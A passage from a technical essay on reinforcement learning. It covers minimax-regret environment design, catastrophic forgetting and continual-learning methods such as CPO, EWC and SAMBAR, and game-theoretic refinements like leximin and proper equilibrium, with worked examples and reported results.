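Neither positive value loss nor MNA separates irreducible regret from regret that training can reduce. At the T-maze junction the agent expects a return of 0 and gets +1 or −1. Positive value loss counts the returns above expectation and MNA counts those below, so each averages about 0.5. More training doesn't lower either score, and a maze that the agent has never solved scores about zero on both. TRACED's prediction error doesn't help if the view after the turn depends on the hidden side, because no model can predict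 that view. Co-learnability could help, since practice at the junction makes no other level easier, but only if its weight is large enough to offset the difficulty score.

The main comparisons for these newer methods do not include ReMiDi. The standard benchmarks would show little difference anyway if, as Beukman and colleagues say, training rarely stalls in this way on them. In an ordinary maze, an agent that has to search for the goal earns somewhat less reward than one that knows the route, but it can still solve the maze. The reported gains are therefore weak evidence of how well any of these methods would handle levels like the T-mazes.

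### Correcting towards the true distribution

SAMPLR, the method from the black-ice driving experiment, lets the adversary choose the levels but trains the agent on simulated transitions in which whatever the agent cannot see is sampled from its true distribution.

In the T-mazes, suppose the goal is on the left 80% of the time in reality. SAMPLR would teach the agent to turn left, however often the adversary presents each side. Turning left earns an average return of $0.8-0.2=0.6$, compared with 0 for a coin flip, but has a regret of 2.0 whenever the goal is on the right. This suits someone who knows the true frequencies and cares about the average more than someone who wants a guarantee on every level.

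SAMPLR corrects what the agent learns on the levels it visits, but the adversary still chooses those levels. Beukman and colleagues point out that SAMPLR assumes the adversary gives some probability to every level that occurs in reality. A regret adversary at equilibrium breaks this assumption because it never picks an ordinary maze.

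## Forgetting when one network serves old and new situations

ReMiDi's mask keeps covered steps out of the updates, but each update still changes weights that the network uses on those steps. How large this side effect is depends on how much the old and new situations have in common. Suppose the agent takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reinforce action $a$ after a new trajectory $\tau$. The log-probability of an action $b$ after an old trajectory $\sigma$ then changes by about

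$$\Delta\log\pi(b\mid\sigma)\approx\eta\,\hat A\;\nabla\log\pi(b\mid\sigma)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(a\mid\tau)$$

where $\hat A$ again estimates how much better $a$ turned out than the policy's average. The dot product is zero if the two gradients involve different weights, as they do in the tabular games. In a neural network almost every weight affects almost every output, so the product is rarely zero.

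A policy with two weights can show this forgetting. It turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$, where $x_1$ is 1 at every junction and $x_2$ is 1 only at junctions in ordinary mazes. Both weights start at zero, so the agent initially turns left half the time everywhere. If left is the correct turn in the ordinary mazes, each update there raises both weights by the same amount. When both reach $\ln 4\approx1.39$, the agent turns left with probability 16/17 in ordinary mazes and 80% of the time in the T-mazes, where only $w_1$ counts. Regret in the right T-maze has risen from 1.0 to 1.6, although the agent was never updated on a T-maze. The weights $w_1=0$ and $w_2=2\ln4$ would produce the same behaviour in ordinary mazes and keep the probability of turning left in the T-mazes at 50%, but the gradient does not reach them because it raises both weights equally.

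One way to reduce forgetting is to make updates more local. *Fuzzy Explainable Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Navigation* (Qin and Zhao, 2026) replaces the critic, the part of the agent that predicts returns, with a set of fuzzy rules that each apply mainly to one region of situations. An update changes a rule only as strongly as the rule applies to the current situation, so predictions for distant regions hardly change. The part that chooses actions is still an ordinary network, which Qin and Zhao protect by other means.

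The study of agents that meet tasks one after another goes by the name of continual reinforcement learning. Its literature calls the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to learn new ones plasticity. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give a common measure of forgetting on task $i$ in a sequence of $N$ tasks:

$$FG_i=\max(p_{i,i}-p_{N,i},\,0)$$

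Here $p_{i,i}$ is the score on task $i$ just after training on it, and $p_{N,i}$ is the score on the same task at the end of training. This measure would miss the damage at the junction, as the solve rates in ReMiDi's experiments do, so detecting that damage requires comparing action probabilities.

### A bound on the lost return

KL divergence makes that comparison. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is $\sum_a p(a)\log\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$, which is zero when they agree and grows as they separate. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use it to bound how much return a policy can lose on an old task. Their setting is a language model that writes an answer token by token, a token being a word or part of one, and receives a reward at the end. If $\tilde\pi$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, then

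$$|J_{\text{old}}(\tilde\pi)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},\qquad \bar D=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

$J_{\text{old}}$ is the expected reward on the old task, $B$ is the largest difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and $H$ is the maximum number of tokens. $\bar D$ is the KL divergence per token, averaged over the old task's prompts $x$, the positions $t$ in the answer, and the partial answers $y_{<t}$ that the old policy generates.

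The proof starts with a single prompt, where two policies' expected rewards differ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance between their distributions over whole answers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the KL divergence. Averaged over prompts, this bound is at most the square root of half the average divergence, because the square root is concave. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the per-token divergences, which is $H\bar D$.

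With a reward range of 1, answers of 100 tokens and a mean KL divergence of 0.0002, the bound is $\sqrt{50\times0.0002}=0.1$. With 1,000 tokens it is about 0.32. Because the loss can never exceed $B$, the bound is uninformative once $\bar D$ reaches $2/H$. It is therefore useful for long answers only if the changes at each token are very small.

For a single decision, the bound can be quite tight. In the T-mazes, $H=1$ and $B=2$, and changing the policy from a coin flip to 80% left turns gives a KL divergence of 0.223. The bound on the change in return is 0.67, and the return in the right T-maze actually falls by 0.6.

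The divergence has to be measured on old-task data, but common training methods measure it on other data. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its optional KL penalty compares the new policy with an earlier one on the current task's prompts. In the two-weight example, the solution that ruins the coin flip and the solution that keeps it behave identically in the ordinary mazes, so they have the same KL divergence there. A penalty on that divergence can only penalise both equally, which also slows learning.

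### Ways to impose the constraint

Qin and Zhao write continual learning as a constrained problem in which the return on each old task may fall by at most $\varepsilon$. They say training can't enforce this directly because the learner doesn't see the old tasks again. Enforcing such a constraint would be easier in ReMiDi, which could measure the old-data divergence at any time because its buffers still hold the covered levels and a simulator can run them.

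When old data are available, the obvious method is replay, which mixes old situations into the new training. In the T-mazes, training on reward has no expected effect on an even mixture, so it would leave the 80% habit unchanged. Either replay has to copy the old action probabilities, or a regret-maximising adversary has to choose the levels. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method from 2019 that combines ordinary reinforcement learning with imitation of stored behaviour.

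Where the old data are gone, one can penalise changes to the weights that mattered for them. Close to the old weights $\tilde\theta$, the KL divergence on old data is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\tilde\theta)^{\top}F\,(\theta-\tilde\theta)$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Each entry on its diagonal is the average squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to one weight, so it measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. At the T-maze junction the entry is 0.25 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. At $w_1=\ln4$ the formula gives a divergence of 0.24, while the true value is 0.223. A penalty of this form keeps $w_1$ near its old value and leaves $w_2$ free to change during learning.

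This is the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. Later work still uses it as a baseline. The method keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, because the full matrix for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries. The approximation gets worse as the weights move away from $\tilde\theta$, and the user has to choose the strength of the penalty beforehand.

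Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would disturb old behaviour. In the two-weight policy, the new update points along $(1,1)$ and the old behaviour depends only on the direction $(1,0)$, so projection leaves $(0,1)$. Gradient episodic memory, an early relative published by David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato in 2017, stores examples from each old task. If an update would raise the loss on any task's examples, the method takes the nearest update that would not. With many old situations, the forbidden directions can fill most of the space, leaving little room to learn anything new.

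Lagrange multipliers set the penalty's strength automatically. The learner minimises the new loss plus a multiplier times the constraint violation, and the multiplier rises while the constraint is violated. This is itself a game between a player that sets the network's weights and one that sets the multiplier. In 2021, Krishnan Raghavan and Prasanna Balaprakash cast forgetting more directly as a two-player game, in which one player maximises the loss from poor generalisation and the other minimises the loss from forgetting. Raghavan and Balaprakash prove that a balance point exists for each task. The refined game allows no such balance because its rules forbid any change on covered levels.

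### Continual Policy Optimization

Luo and colleagues build a method on the Fisher approximation. They abbreviate its name to CPO, which is also the usual abbreviation of an older and different algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization. Continual Policy Optimization works as follows:

1. Train on the first task with an ordinary reinforcement learning loss.
2. Record how far each weight moved. Within each block of weights, add the fraction $p$ that moved most to a protected set.
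3. Train on the next task with an extra loss, $\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}|\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k|$, where $S$ is the protected set and $\tilde\theta$ the weights at the end of the previous task.
4. Add the weights that moved most this time to the set, and go back to step 3.

Movement is a proxy for Fisher information, which would take extra gradient computations and samples from the old policy to estimate. Luo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared movement of weight $k$ is proportional to $C_kF_{kk}$, where $C_k$ depends on how consistently reward pushed the weight in one direction. If $C_k$ is similar across weights, ranking them by movement gives the same order as ranking them by Fisher information. The proxy works in the two-weight policy because training on T-mazes moves only $w_1$.

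The model's abilities from before the first task are unprotected during that task, because the protected set is still empty. Behaviour learned early in a long sequence of tasks is also less safe, because the extra loss compares the weights with their values at the end of the previous task, so small shifts can add up.

In the tests, Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, learned five tasks in turn: questions from medical books, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in per cent, first just after it learned each task and then after it had learned all five. The drop is the difference between these averages. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO.

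| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Drop | Drop, 2 billion | Drop, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Continual Policy Optimization | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

Continual Policy Optimization learned roughly as much as GSPO and retained far more of what it learned in the two larger models. More than half of its 11.4-point lead over GSPO at 4 billion parameters came from navigation, where it finished at 73.7% and GSPO at 43.2%. In the smallest model, it forgot roughly as much as plain GRPO, though it had also learned more.

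Both the choice of weights to protect and the use of an absolute penalty seem to matter. At 4 billion parameters, protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO. Protecting the right weights with a squared penalty instead of an absolute one gave 57.4%. A squared penalty exerts almost no pull on a weight that has moved only slightly, while an absolute one pulls with constant force, and Luo and colleagues think that many small movements add up to forgetting. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to judge how stable these gaps are.

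Luo and colleagues conclude from the same results that GRPO's KL penalty fails to mitigate forgetting, because it lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks without consistently improving final accuracy. But the penalty did reduce the drop in accuracy, from 10.9 to 6.5 points in one model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the other. This is partly because a model that learns less has less to forget. Still, a penalty on new-task data appears to give some protection in practice, though it guarantees none.

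### Robot policies that learn one task after another

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Retraining one on a new chore can erase the old ones, and the data behind the old ones are often unavailable. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRL-VLA*, require the return on the previous task to fall by no more than a tolerance $\delta$, and look for quantities that control the loss. Their theorem bounds it by

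$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,M_{\text{old}}\,D_{\text{old}},\qquad D_{\text{old}}=\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi^{\text{old}})\big]}$$

The expectation is over situations the old policy encounters on the old task. $M_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage magnitude, the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the old policy's average. A similar bound limits the gain on the new task to $M_{\text{new}}D_{\text{new}}/(1-\gamma)$. Restricting policy changes everywhere shrinks both bounds, so Zeng and colleagues instead try to reduce $M_{\text{old}}$ without constraining $M_{\text{new}}$.

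Zeng and colleagues use two critics. Both receive the instruction as well as the image, so they can value the same scene differently for different tasks. One critic is frozen to preserve the old value estimates, while the other keeps learning from the complete returns of runs on the new task. The policy trains with PPO, plus one term that keeps values along a trajectory consistent with the frozen critic and another that limits the KL divergence at each step. They report better retention and learning than their baselines on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

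The theorem motivates this design but guarantees little. With $\gamma=0.99$ the leading factor is 19,800. A KL divergence of 0.0002 then gives a bound of 396 times $M_{\text{old}}$, for a task where success pays 1 and the return can't fall by more than 1. Nor can a better critic push $M_{\text{old}}$ towards zero by this argument. The limit that Zeng and colleagues derive for it is

$$M_{\text{old}}\le R_{\max}+(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_V+(1+\gamma)\,\|V_{\text{old}}\|_\infty$$

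where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\varepsilon_V$ the critic's error and $\|V_{\text{old}}\|_\infty$ the largest old value. If the largest reward and the largest value are both 1, a perfect critic still leaves the limit at 2.99. The derivation also has the critic's error reduced on old-task data, although the problem statement gives the agent no access to any.

Shrivastava, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SAMBAR*, apply multipliers to the weights themselves. The robot learns each new chore from demonstrations, under the constraint that its weights $\theta$ stay at an anchor $z$. For each weight the anchor is an average of the current value and the value before this task, $\theta_{\text{prev}}$:

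$$z=\frac{\Omega\,\theta+\bar\Omega\,\theta_{\text{prev}}}{\Omega+\bar\Omega}$$

$\Omega$ is the weight's importance for the new task, estimated once from squared gradients, and $\bar\Omega$ is its average importance for all earlier tasks. Each training step changes $\theta$ to reduce the imitation loss plus $u(\theta-z)+\frac{\rho}{2}(\theta-z)^2$ summed over the weights, then adds $\rho(\theta-z)$ to the multiplier $u$, with $\rho=0.02$ in the main tests, and recomputes the anchor $z$. After the last step, the method includes $\Omega$ in the average $\bar\Omega$. It needs no old demonstrations, but whoever trained the pretrained model would have to release an importance value for each of its weights.

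A little algebra shows what the anchor does. The gap that the price acts on is

$$\theta-z=\frac{\bar\Omega}{\Omega+\bar\Omega}\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}})$$

If a weight mattered nine times as much to the old tasks as to the new one, 90% of its movement counts as violation. If the ratio is reversed, only 10% does, so the penalty on that weight grows a ninth as fast for the same movement. But unless the weight had no importance for the old tasks, the violation reaches zero only when the weight returns to its old value. If the method ran for long enough, it would therefore undo most of what the robot has just learned. It strikes a good balance between old and new tasks only if training stops at the right time, and Shrivastava and colleagues report the best checkpoint of every method.

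Their hardest test starts with a policy that can already perform 32 LIBERO tasks and trains it on three more in sequence. The table gives success rates in per cent after training on the third new task, averaged over five seeds. LoRA trains a small add-on to the network and freezes the rest.

| Method | 32 original tasks | First new task | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old demonstrations | 95.4 | 100 | 98 | 88 |
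| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.9 | 0 | 60 | 84 |
| LoRA, supervised | 45.4 | 0 | 18 | 92 |
| LoRA, reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 0 | 36 | 90 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| SAMBAR, equal importance | 89.8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SAMBAR | 88.2 | 84 | 70 | 82 |

SAMBAR is the only method without old demonstrations that still performs the first new task, though replay beats it in every column. The comparison somewhat favors SAMBAR because it trained for 20,000 steps per task and the supervised baselines trained for 10,000. Elastic weight consolidation also used SAMBAR's penalty strength of 0.02, which was probably a poor setting for it, since it forgot more than fine-tuning with no protection.

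Policies pretrained on 117 tasks forgot much less than those pretrained on 32. Supervised fine-tuning on one new chore, heating a moka pot, cut success on the original tasks from 93.2% to 89.0% for the 117-task policy and from 93.9% to 56.1% for the 32-task policy. Shrivastava and colleagues credit the broader pretraining. But the 117-task policy saw 32,000 training examples of the new chore and the 32-task policy saw 160,000, at different learning rates, so some of the difference may come from the amount of retraining.

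### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A policy that learns by reinforcement might drift so little that it needs none of these devices. *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) makes the best-known case for this. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained each model both by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, and by GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They varied the training settings dozens of times and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping other abilities. At the same new-task accuracy, the models trained by reinforcement kept their other abilities almost intact, while the supervised ones lost a good deal.

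Their explanation is that reinforcement learning stays close to the starting policy because it samples the model's own answers and raises the probability of the good ones. Suppose a model must name any even digit, and at first gives 4 a probability of 0.4, 6 a probability of 0.1 and odd digits the remaining 0.5. The nearest policy that is always right keeps the four-to-one ratio between 4 and 6, giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting policy. Supervised training on labels that are always 6 moves the model to a divergence of 2.30.

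Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They retrained it to tell even from odd digits and measured its accuracy on clothing. Across training methods, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% for language models. The network forgot even less than under reinforcement learning when they used supervised training on labels computed to change it least, so the answers a model learns from matter more than the algorithm.

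The two-weight policy suggests how new-task divergence can predict forgetting even though only divergence on old data counts. Gradient training moves the policy's weights along a fixed line, so the further behaviour moves in the ordinary mazes, the further it moves in the T-mazes. New-task divergence therefore predicts forgetting very well under this training, but other weights with the same new-task divergence would cause none. A measure that predicts forgetting well for one way of training doesn't, in general, protect old behaviour when used as a constraint.

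Two other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Song Lai and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgot less over a sequence of image-and-text tasks, and they attributed this to the way it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Howard Chen and colleagues attributed it to training on the model's own outputs, and found that the KL penalty mattered little. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four objectives that differed in whether they learned from wrong answers and whether they used the model's own outputs. Their results favour Chen's account, because the methods that used the model's own outputs retained more, including one that did not learn from wrong answers. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did almost no harm to instruction following in a family of DeepSeek models, though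 the paper tested only that ability. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internals of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the attention heads' original function but learned the new task more slowly, and divergence in the outputs did not fully predict what the model forgot.

Luo and colleagues dispute that reinforcement learning resists forgetting by nature. They point out that Lai's group tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model, so it may already have been trained on much of the material. Their own five tasks date from 2025, and the model assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers. With GRPO and GSPO, scores on these tasks fell 9 to 15 points between when the model learned each task and the end of the sequence. Both methods also damaged abilities the model had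 before this training. The 4-billion-parameter model's average on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 50.9% with GSPO.

Supervised fine-tuning lost more in all these comparisons, and brought that last average down to 44.9%. So the data of Luo and colleagues refute the claim that reinforcement learning hardly forgets, but are consistent with the claim that it forgets less. The data don't show that the age of the datasets made the difference, because the benchmark also uses longer sequences of tasks, while *RL's Razor* used single new tasks. Luo and colleagues present Shenfeld's explanation as partly a matter of GRPO's KL penalty, but their trial of the penalty doesn't test that explanation, because Shenfeld's models were trained without one.

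The robot results support the same conclusion. After one new task, reinforcement learning with LoRA kept 84.0% success on the 32 original tasks, and supervised LoRA kept 75.4%. After three new tasks, both had about 45% success, and neither could still do the first new task. However, the reinforcement learner had a short supervised warm-up before each task, which may have caused some of the forgetting.

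Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the other half of the comparison in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that supervised fine-tuning has a bad reputation because researchers tune it badly. Researchers usually pick the learning rate and batch size that give the best score on the new task. In a tool-use experiment, a gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower than that choice on the new task and 9.27 points higher on older abilities. The tool-use test has 97 examples, so the loss on the new task is about one example. They also recreated the experiment in which Chen's group had found the most forgetting from supervised training. With other settings, supervised training matched GRPO on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

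Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old ones. Under this rule, supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well as self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen a demonstration. Self-distillation was less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but it also forgot a lot when they chose its settings for the new task alone.

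This weakens any comparison whose settings were tuned only for the new task. It weakens *RL's Razor* less, because that paper compared the best trade-offs over many settings, unless its search left out gentle settings. It may also apply to the results of Luo and colleagues, whose reinforcement learners might have forgotten less at a lower learning rate. In their table, GSPO learned more than GRPO and also forgot more.

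For the maze agent the dispute changes little. ReMiDi already trains by reinforcement, so it already has whatever protection that gives.

### Rejecting updates that break solved tasks

An alternative to shaping each update is to test its result and discard the update if an old skill has suffered. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, evaluate RELAI-VCL, a tool of this kind from their own company. It edits the harness (the prompts, tools and control code) around a model whose weights stay fixed, GPT-5.5 in these tests. GPT-5.5 also proposes the edits, and the search rejects any that improves new tasks by breaking tasks the agent could already solve.

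The evaluation used 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of automatically checked computer tasks. Each optimiser had 200 trial runs to improve the agent on 12 of the tasks, then 200 more on all 22. The comparison optimisers, GEPA and Meta Harness, have no built-in rule against regressions. The figures are pass rates in per cent.

| Agent | 12 tasks, after round 1 | All 22, after round 1 | All 22, after round 2 |
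|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 62.5 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 72.7 |
| Meta Harness | 66.6 | 68.2 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 77.3 |

RELAI-VCL led throughout, but by small margins. Each agent attempted each task twice, and RELAI-VCL finished with 34 successes out of 44 (77.3%) against GEPA's 32 (72.7%). The three optimisers also differ in what they may edit and how they search. We can't tell how much the rejection rule contributed, because RELAI-VCL wasn't tested without it.

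Chance can make any such test give the wrong result. If an edit lowers the success rate on a task from 100% to 70%, the agent still passes two trials out of two 49% of the time. A strict test can also reject an edit that changed nothing. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on each of 12 tasks will fail at least one of 24 trials in 92% of cases.

A maze agent would allow a more precise test, because the program can read its action probabilities directly. After each update, the program could compare the network with a saved copy on the stored T-mazes and restore the previous weights if the KL divergence exceeded 0.02. By the bound above, the return in either T-maze could then change by at most 0.2. But rejecting an update doesn't give the agent a better one. In the two-weight policy, every update raises both weights, and the divergence reaches 0.02 when they are at about 0.4. The test would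 reject every later update, leaving the agent stuck turning left 69% of the time in the ordinary mazes. Projection would let it keep learning by changing only $w_2$.

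## Holding performance fixed in place of actions

A test on action probabilities rejects every large change in behaviour, even harmless ones. The refined game has the same drawback, since it freezes the agent's actions on covered levels even where other actions would score equally well. Suppose a family has three levels that look identical, and in each the agent chooses once among A, B and C. The table gives the regrets.

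| Level | A | B | C | A or B, half the time each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the agent plays actions A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its regret is $2b+c$ on level 1 and $2a+c$ on level 2. These add up to 2 for every policy, so the larger is at least 1, and it equals 1 exactly when $a=b$. The minimax regret policies are therefore the even mix of A and B, pure C, and every blend of those two policies. The adversary plays levels 1 and 2 half the time each and never plays level 3, where regret is at most 0.5.

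Suppose the first round ends with the even mix. The agent has only one observation, so the refined game freezes its whole policy, and the second adversary collects a regret of 0.5 on level 3. A performance constraint asks only that the new policy $\pi'$ do no worse than the old policy $\pi$ on each covered level:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')\le\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta'$$

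This permits a switch to C, which leaves regret at 1 on levels 1 and 2 and lowers it to 0 on level 3.

A policy that satisfies the freeze has the same regret as before on every covered level, so it also satisfies the performance constraint. The agent can therefore choose any policy the freeze allows, and possibly others, so its worst regret on the uncovered levels at equilibrium is never higher than under the freeze. The old policy is still available, so the refinement keeps the minimax guarantee. In a finite family, an equilibrium still exists if the agent may randomise over whole policies, because the constraints are then linear in the probabilities.

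### Leximin

Leximin breaks ties between policies with equal worst cases. To apply it to regret, we sort each policy's regrets from highest to lowest and choose the policy with the lower regret at the first position where the two lists differ. Pure C has sorted regrets of (1, 1, 0) and the even mix has (1, 1, 0.5), so C is better under leximin.

After sorting, it no longer matters which level each regret came from. In an example from Beukman and colleagues, one action has regrets of 1, 2 and 1 in three possible states, and another has 1, 0 and 2. Sorted, these are (2, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), so leximin prefers the second action, although it does worse in the last state.

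A BLP policy, the result of repeated refined games, need not satisfy leximin. In the three-level family, every blend of C and the even mix is a possible BLP policy, and regret on level 3 ranges from 0 to 0.5 across these blends. Beukman and colleagues note that their refinement applies only to second-worst levels the agent can distinguish from those already covered.

The leximin policy is always one of the possible BLP policies. If the first round ends with it, no later round can lower the worst regret on the uncovered levels while leaving the covered levels unchanged, because that would improve the sorted list, which is impossible for a leximin policy. Every later round can therefore keep it, but nothing in the refined game makes the first round more likely to end with it.

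Repeated rounds with the performance constraint do lead to leximin. In each round, every solution's regret on each level the adversary uses equals the value of that round. A solution with less regret on one of them would bring the adversary's average regret below that value, which the equilibrium rules out. Later rounds therefore cannot lower these regrets, and the constraint stops them from rising. Each new round then minimises the worst regret that remains. Once every level is covered, the sorted list of regrets is the leximin one, whichever solutions the earlier rounds found.

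### Dresher's procedure

Game theorists have known a similar procedure since Dresher (1961), in *Games of Strategy*. Miltersen and Sørensen (2006), in *Computing Proper Equilibria of Zero-Sum Games*, reproduce it as Eric van Damme restated it. For a player who wants a high payoff in a zero-sum game, it runs as follows:

1. Find the value of the game and the set of all strategies that guarantee it.
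2. If these strategies all earn the same against everything the opponent can still do, stop and use any of them.
3. Otherwise, confine the opponent to mistakes, which are the pure strategies against which some optimal strategy earns more than the value.
4. Solve the game in which the player chooses only among the optimal strategies and the opponent only among the mistakes. Return to step 2.

Miltersen and Sørensen illustrate it with a variant of matching pennies. Bob hides a penny heads up or tails up, or only pretends to hide one. Alice guesses which side is up and wins the penny if she is right.

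| Alice's guess | Heads up | Tails up | No penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bob can keep Alice's payoff at 0 by hiding no penny, so the value is 0. Every guess guarantees Alice at least 0, so even always guessing heads is optimal. If Bob hides a penny, Alice can earn more than 0 by guessing correctly, so hiding one is a mistake. In the next stage Bob must hide a penny. If Alice guesses heads with probability $h$, she earns $h$ against heads up and $1-h$ against tails up. The smaller of these is largest at $h=\tfrac12$, so guessing heads half the time is the only strategy left.

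Alice cannot see whether Bob has hidden a penny, so a constraint on her actions would preserve whatever guess the first stage produced. If she always guessed heads, she would keep earning nothing against a penny hidden tails up. A constraint on her performance only requires her to earn at least 0 when there is no penny, so she can switch to guessing heads and tails with equal probability.

Freezing actions is enough when a player can see the opponent's mistake. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes a version of matching pennies in which Bob always hides a real penny and may openly give Alice another as a gift. Standard software produced a strategy for Alice that guesses evenly when there is no gift and always guesses heads after one. Always guessing heads guarantees her only the gift itself, 1 penny, while guessing evenly would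 earn her 1.5 on average. Bob never gives a gift in equilibrium, so Alice is free to act differently after one in the refined game, and its second round would make her guess evenly there too.

Dresher's definition of a mistake also differs slightly from the refined game's definition of an uncovered level. *Mistakes in Games* (Ganzfried, 2019) defines a mistake as a strategy that has probability zero in every Nash equilibrium, which agrees with Dresher's definition in zero-sum games. In the refined game, a level is uncovered if one particular adversary did not use it, even if another equilibrium adversary would. Ganzfried tests whether a strategy is a mistake with two linear programs, one that finds the value of the game and one that finds the highest probability any equilibrium gives the strategy.

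### Proper equilibrium

Van Damme proved that if both players choose strategies by Dresher's procedure, the result is a proper equilibrium, a concept due to Roger Myerson. Suppose both players use every pure strategy with positive probability, but use a worse reply at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as a better one, for some small number $\varepsilon$. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such pairs of strategies as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Before the limit, players still make mistakes, but the more payoff a mistake loses, the less often they make it.

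This is why Alice guesses heads and tails with equal probability. If she guessed heads more often, hiding a penny heads up would be worse for Bob than hiding it tails up, so he would hardly ever hide one heads up. Nearly all the pennies he did hide would then be tails up, and tails would be her better guess. She would then hardly ever guess heads, which contradicts the assumption that she guessed heads more often.

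A second example shows how cautious the concept is. Alice chooses between two positions, and in each Bob has one chance to go wrong. She gets 1 if he errs in the first, 2 if he errs in the second, and 0 if he doesn't err. If she always chose the second, Bob could take care only there and leave her with 0. She therefore chooses the first with probability $p=2/3$, which solves $p=2(1-p)$, and any error-prone strategy of Bob's then gives her at least two-thirds on average. An adversary confined to uncovered levels poses the same threat, because it picks the levels that hurt the agent most, however rarely they occur in use.

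Dresher's original procedure lists every corner of the set of optimal strategies, and the number of corners can grow exponentially. Miltersen and Sørensen avoid the list by carrying earlier results forward as constraints. In terms of regret, stage $t$ of their method solves

$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{cases}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\le v_i & \text{if stage } i<t \text{ settled level } \theta\\ \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi)\le z & \text{for all other levels}\end{cases}$$

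where $v_i$ is the value found at stage $i$. The first line is the performance constraint. A second linear program then determines which levels remain for the next stage. Every stage settles at least one level, so the number of programs grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

The programs are still too large for a maze agent because they need a variable for every deterministic policy. Miltersen and Sørensen's later method takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but a tree of all mazes and trajectories is also far too large. Both methods depend on the game being zero-sum. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form* (2026) describes Miltersen and Sørensen's algorithm as the only one that does not rely on sorting all of a player's pure strategies by payoff.

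### Learning with priorities and tolerances

Reinforcement learning can approximate this kind of staged optimisation. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give the agent several reward functions in order of priority. The agent maximises the first, then maximises the second among the policies that still maximise the first, and so on. The designer fixes the order beforehand, unlike in leximin.

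One of their algorithms learns an estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ of the return in reward $i$ after action $a$ in situation $s$. Starting with all actions, $\Delta_0=A$, it filters them once per reward:

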